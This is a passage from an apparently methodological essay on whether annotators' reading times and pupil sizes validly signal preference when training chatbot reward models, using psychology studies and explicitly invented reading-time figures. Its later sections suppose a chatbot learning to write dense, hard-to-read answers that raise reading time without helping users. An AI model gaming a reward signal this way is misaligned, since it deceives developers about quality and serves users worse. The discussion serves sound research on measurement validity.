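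But pupils also widen for much duller reasons. In 1964, Hess and Polt themselves found that mental arithmetic had this effect. Two years later, Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty asked people to listen to strings of digits and repeat them. People's pupils widened as they heard the digits and narrowed again as they repeated them, and the changes were faster when the task was harder. The last digit of a random string is no more interesting than the first, but by then people have more to remember. Pupil size therefore fails the discriminant requirement as a measure of interest, because it also follows memory load. (It follows brightness as well, which is awkward for any experiment with pictures.)

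The data still supported part of the original interpretation. In *Influence of Reading Speed on Pupil Size*, Barral, Kosunen and Jacucci asked ten students to read abstracts and press a key as soon as they could tell whether each one was relevant to a given topic. They discarded data from two students whose eyes the eye-tracker couldn't follow accurately. Just after the key press, pupils were larger for relevant abstracts than for irrelevant ones, with medians of 0.80 and 0.66 above each text's average on the eye-tracker's scale.

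The difference was statistically significant when students read at normal speed (medians of 0.93 and 0.80), but not when they read fast or skimmed. Barral and colleagues conclude that reading speed affects how well pupil size indicates relevance. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. The gap between the medians was larger when students read fast (0.91 and 0.70), and with at most eight readers, one or two people can determine whether a result is significant.

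Pupil size can contain information about relevance when the lighting and the task stay the same. Even then, the pupil may widen because the reader is thinking harder about a relevant abstract, so effort would still be the immediate cause. Relevance is also different from approval. An annotator who notices that a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine has found something highly relevant, and would presumably pay close attention to it.

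### Adding the signal to what the developer already knows

A developer with a set of timed labels can test whether the times add anything to cheaper information. The first step is to predict people's choices from the length and surprisal of the two answers. The second is to add the time and see whether predictions improve on new data. For a preference pair, the full version might be

score gap = a × length difference + b × surprisal difference + c × time difference

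where the Bradley-Terry formula turns the score gap into a probability. To account for annotator identity, the developer can divide each time by that annotator's average. Otherwise the times may help only by revealing who made the choice, since a slow annotator may also have unusual tastes.

If adding time doesn't improve the predictions, there is little reason to use it, because length and surprisal can be calculated without timing anybody. If it does improve them, something besides length and surprisal is affecting the times. That could be endorsement, or a kind of difficulty that surprisal misses, such as a long argument made of ordinary words.

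The test can also be too strict. Suppose one answer is longer because it covers a case that the other leaves out. Readers may spend time on the extra paragraph because they value it, but an adjustment for length will attribute most of that time to the word count.

### Shuffling the signal

If a reward model improves after a developer adds an effort signal, the developer can test whether the signal's content was responsible by retraining the model with the signal's values shuffled across items. The GazeReward experiments lacked this control. ResponseRank's random rankings served a similar purpose, and they performed as well as real response times.

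The test needs more than one shuffle because training results vary from run to run. If the signal's content makes no difference, a run with the real values has a 1 in 20 chance of beating every one of 19 shuffled runs.

The result of shuffling also depends on which items swap values. If any item can swap with any other, shuffling destroys every connection between time and text, including the one with length. Real times might then do better than shuffled ones just because they contain information about length. If the developer swaps times only between answers of similar length that the same annotator read, the shuffled times still reflect length and the annotator's speed. Real times can then do better only if they contain some other information.

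Even then, the information could be about difficulty instead of endorsement.

### Varying difficulty and value separately

In most collections of answers, difficulty and value are correlated, but an experiment can separate them. Suppose researchers choose the question of how to stop a bicycle chain from slipping. They write a useful answer and a useless one, which gives sound advice about the brakes. They then write an easy and a hard version of each, with the same number of words, and show each reader one of the four at random. The table gives invented average reading times.

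| Version | Useless | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 s | 32 s |
| Hard | 50 s | 52 s |

Difficulty adds 20 seconds and value adds 2. Reading time does respond to value, but it responds ten times as much to difficulty.

Now suppose a developer has only ordinary data, in which 80% of the useful answers are hard but only 20% of the useless ones are. This could easily happen with technical questions. The average times would be

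useful answers: 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 32 = 48 seconds

useless answers: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 seconds

Only 2 seconds of the 14-second gap in reading time come from the difference in usefulness. The other 12 come from the difference in difficulty, so the gap makes reading time look like a much better measure of usefulness than it is.

For beginners' questions, the best answers may be the plain ones. If 20% of the useful answers and 80% of the useless ones are hard, the average reading time becomes 36 seconds for useful answers and 46 for useless ones. A developer who had tested reading time on the technical questions would then be rewarding useless answers, even though readers respond to difficulty and value as before.

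Adjusting the ordinary data for difficulty can replace the experiment only if the measure of difficulty is very accurate. Suppose a readability formula misclassifies 10% of the technical answers, calling some hard answers easy and some easy ones hard. Among the answers it calls easy, 31% of the useful ones are really hard, compared with 3% of the useless ones. The useful ones therefore average 38.2 seconds and the useless ones 30.5. The gap among the answers it calls hard is the same, at 7.6 seconds. Adjusting with a formula that classifies 90% of answers correctly thus still makes the effect of value look almost four times as large as it is.

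One problem with the experiment is that it may be too small to detect the effect of value. If individual reading times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds within each of the four versions, the effect of difficulty reaches two standard errors with 16 readings, but the effect of value needs about 1,600. A researcher running a small study could detect the effect of difficulty and wrongly conclude that value has no effect.

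It is also hard to change an answer's difficulty without changing its value, because many people find plain answers more useful. Other readers should therefore rate the four versions for difficulty and value, to check that the researchers changed what they meant to change. The results may also depend on how the researchers made the text difficult, since convoluted sentences might not affect reading in the same way as a hard proof.

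The effect of value could also depend on difficulty. If readers spent 60 seconds on the hard, useful version instead of 52, value would add 2 seconds to an easy answer and 10 to a hard one. This could happen if people kept reading hard text only when it helped them. The extra time would then be effort they chose to make, and reading time would be a better sign of value for hard answers than for easy ones.

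### Comparing the signal with a considered judgement

None of this replaces asking people what they think once they have had time to form an opinion. An annotator could return to a sample of pairs a day later, check the facts and choose again without seeing their first choice. In the bicycle chain example, the developer could ask whether the repair worked.

The most informative pairs are those where the signal and the original click favour different answers. Suppose the later judgements support the click in 70 out of 100 such pairs, and in 90 out of 100 pairs where the two agree. Replacing the click with the signal would then be a mistake, because the click is right more often when they differ. But the signal still helps to identify doubtful labels, which the developer could ask somebody to check.

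A considered judgement can also be wrong, since people can miss the same error twice. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted labels to check a measure against. A match between the signal and the later judgement also doesn't show the direction of influence, because putting effort into an answer may change what somebody thinks of it.

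### When effort raises liking

People sometimes value a thing more because they worked for it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, gave 52 students either a plain storage box to assemble or an identical box already assembled. The students then bid for the box with their own money. Anyone who bid at least a randomly drawn price bought the box at that price, so students had nothing to gain from understating its value. The builders bid $0.78 on average, compared with $0.48 for the others. They also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 out of 7, compared with 2.50.

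In a second experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes and bid $0.23 for their own work. Other people bid $0.05 for the same objects, and $0.27 for origami made by experts.

More effort didn't always produce a higher value. In a third experiment, 118 people worked in pairs with small Lego sets and then bid on their own set and their partner's.

| What happened to the set | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set |
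|---|---|---|
| It arrived assembled | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| The participant built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| The participant built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

People who built their set and then took it apart spent more time on it than those who only built it, but bid about half as much. People who had to stop before finishing a storage box bid $0.59, compared with $1.46 for those who finished. Norton and colleagues conclude that labour increases value only when it succeeds.

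Later studies mostly support the effect. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) found it again and traced it to a feeling of ownership. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 45 studies of people who assembled or customised products and found an average effect of d = 0.57. Studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.38. With an effect of that size, if valuations follow a bell curve, someone who made a product would value it more than someone who didn't in about 61 of every 100 comparisons.

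How much people value something may depend less on how much work they put into it than on whether they made it. In *When and how does labour lead to love?* (2018), Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood asked 64 children aged five and six to assemble foam monsters and to show how much they valued them by distributing ten coins. The children raised their valuation of the monster they had built by 0.92 coins and lowered that of an identical one by 0.06. Attaching ten pieces instead of five made no significant difference, either in this study or in another with 128 children. But Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that the task was fun, so the extra pieces may not have felt like extra effort.

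Annotators read text and don't usually build anything, so the closest evidence comes from three experiments by Pelled. Some people put the pieces of a health message in the right order, and others only read it. In the first experiment, those who only read the message rated it slightly higher, and in the second there was no difference. In the third, which used a message about sunscreen, greater effort went with higher ratings of the text. People also put a higher price on the editing work if they had done it themselves, but not if it had been harder. Among those who didn't choose the page's colours as well, the average price was $14.32 after the easy version, $12.89 after the hard one and $10.83 after only reading.

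The effect on annotators is therefore probably small, and it shouldn't occur when they never understand the answer, because they have no success to enjoy. But if the effect exists, it would undermine the comparison with considered judgements. An annotator who struggles through a dense answer and finally understands it might rate it highly the next day for that reason. Long reading times would then coincide with high ratings that are sincere, and a chatbot trained on either measure would learn to write dense answers.

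The experiment with four versions can detect this if readers also rate what they read. The researchers choose the version at random, so if the hard version gets higher ratings than the easy one with the same advice, difficulty must have raised them. (Difficulty might have made the writer sound like an expert, rather than raising ratings through the reader's effort, but a developer should worry about both.) Asking whether the chain still slips avoids the problem, since hard-to-read instructions don't make a repair work any better.

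### Testing again after training

A signal that passes all these tests can still fail once a chatbot has learned to increase it, as Goodhart's law suggests. Suppose half of the answers in the technical dataset are useful, which makes the average reading time 41 seconds. If training on reading time makes every answer hard and leaves half of them useful, the average rises to 51 seconds. A developer who looks only at the signal will see a clear improvement, though users have gained nothing. The gap between useful and useless answers has also shrunk from 14 seconds to 2, so the signal contains much less information about usefulness.

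The developer therefore needs to collect new answers from the trained chatbot, time people as they read them and ask for considered judgements. Those judgements should stay out of the training data so that they remain an independent check. A good result applies only to this version of the chatbot, because further training may teach it a different way to keep people reading.

Using the signal can also change how annotators behave. If they learn that their employer treats slow reading as careful reading, some will wait before they click. Wallach and colleagues include such side effects under "consequential validity", which concerns the consequences of measuring something.

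### Using a signal that passes only some tests

Many effort signals will give mixed results, like the reading times in the bicycle example. Reading time there does vary with value, so a developer could defensibly use it to weight labels, but only within groups of similar items, such as answers of about the same length and difficulty read by the same annotator. ResponseRank partly meets this condition by grouping by annotator and length.

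Even within such groups, the weights should stay close to equal. With a difference of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, the answer that takes longer to read is the more useful one only about 53 times in 100. If the developer can't tell which answers are equally difficult, it would be better to leave the weights unchanged.

The same reading times are much better for finding difficult answers. A hard answer takes longer to read than an easy one about 76% of the time. A developer could use unusually long times to flag items for a second annotator or an expert, or to find answers that need plainer wording. The original label keeps its full weight in the meantime, so flagging an item by mistake costs some money but doesn't distort the training data.

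A signal isn't worth using if its real values do no better than shuffled ones, if it favours useful answers in one dataset and useless ones in the next, or if training raises it while considered judgements stay the same. Including such a signal can do harm, as response times did in the MultiPref experiment, and leaving it out loses almost nothing, because the label still records which answer the annotator preferred.
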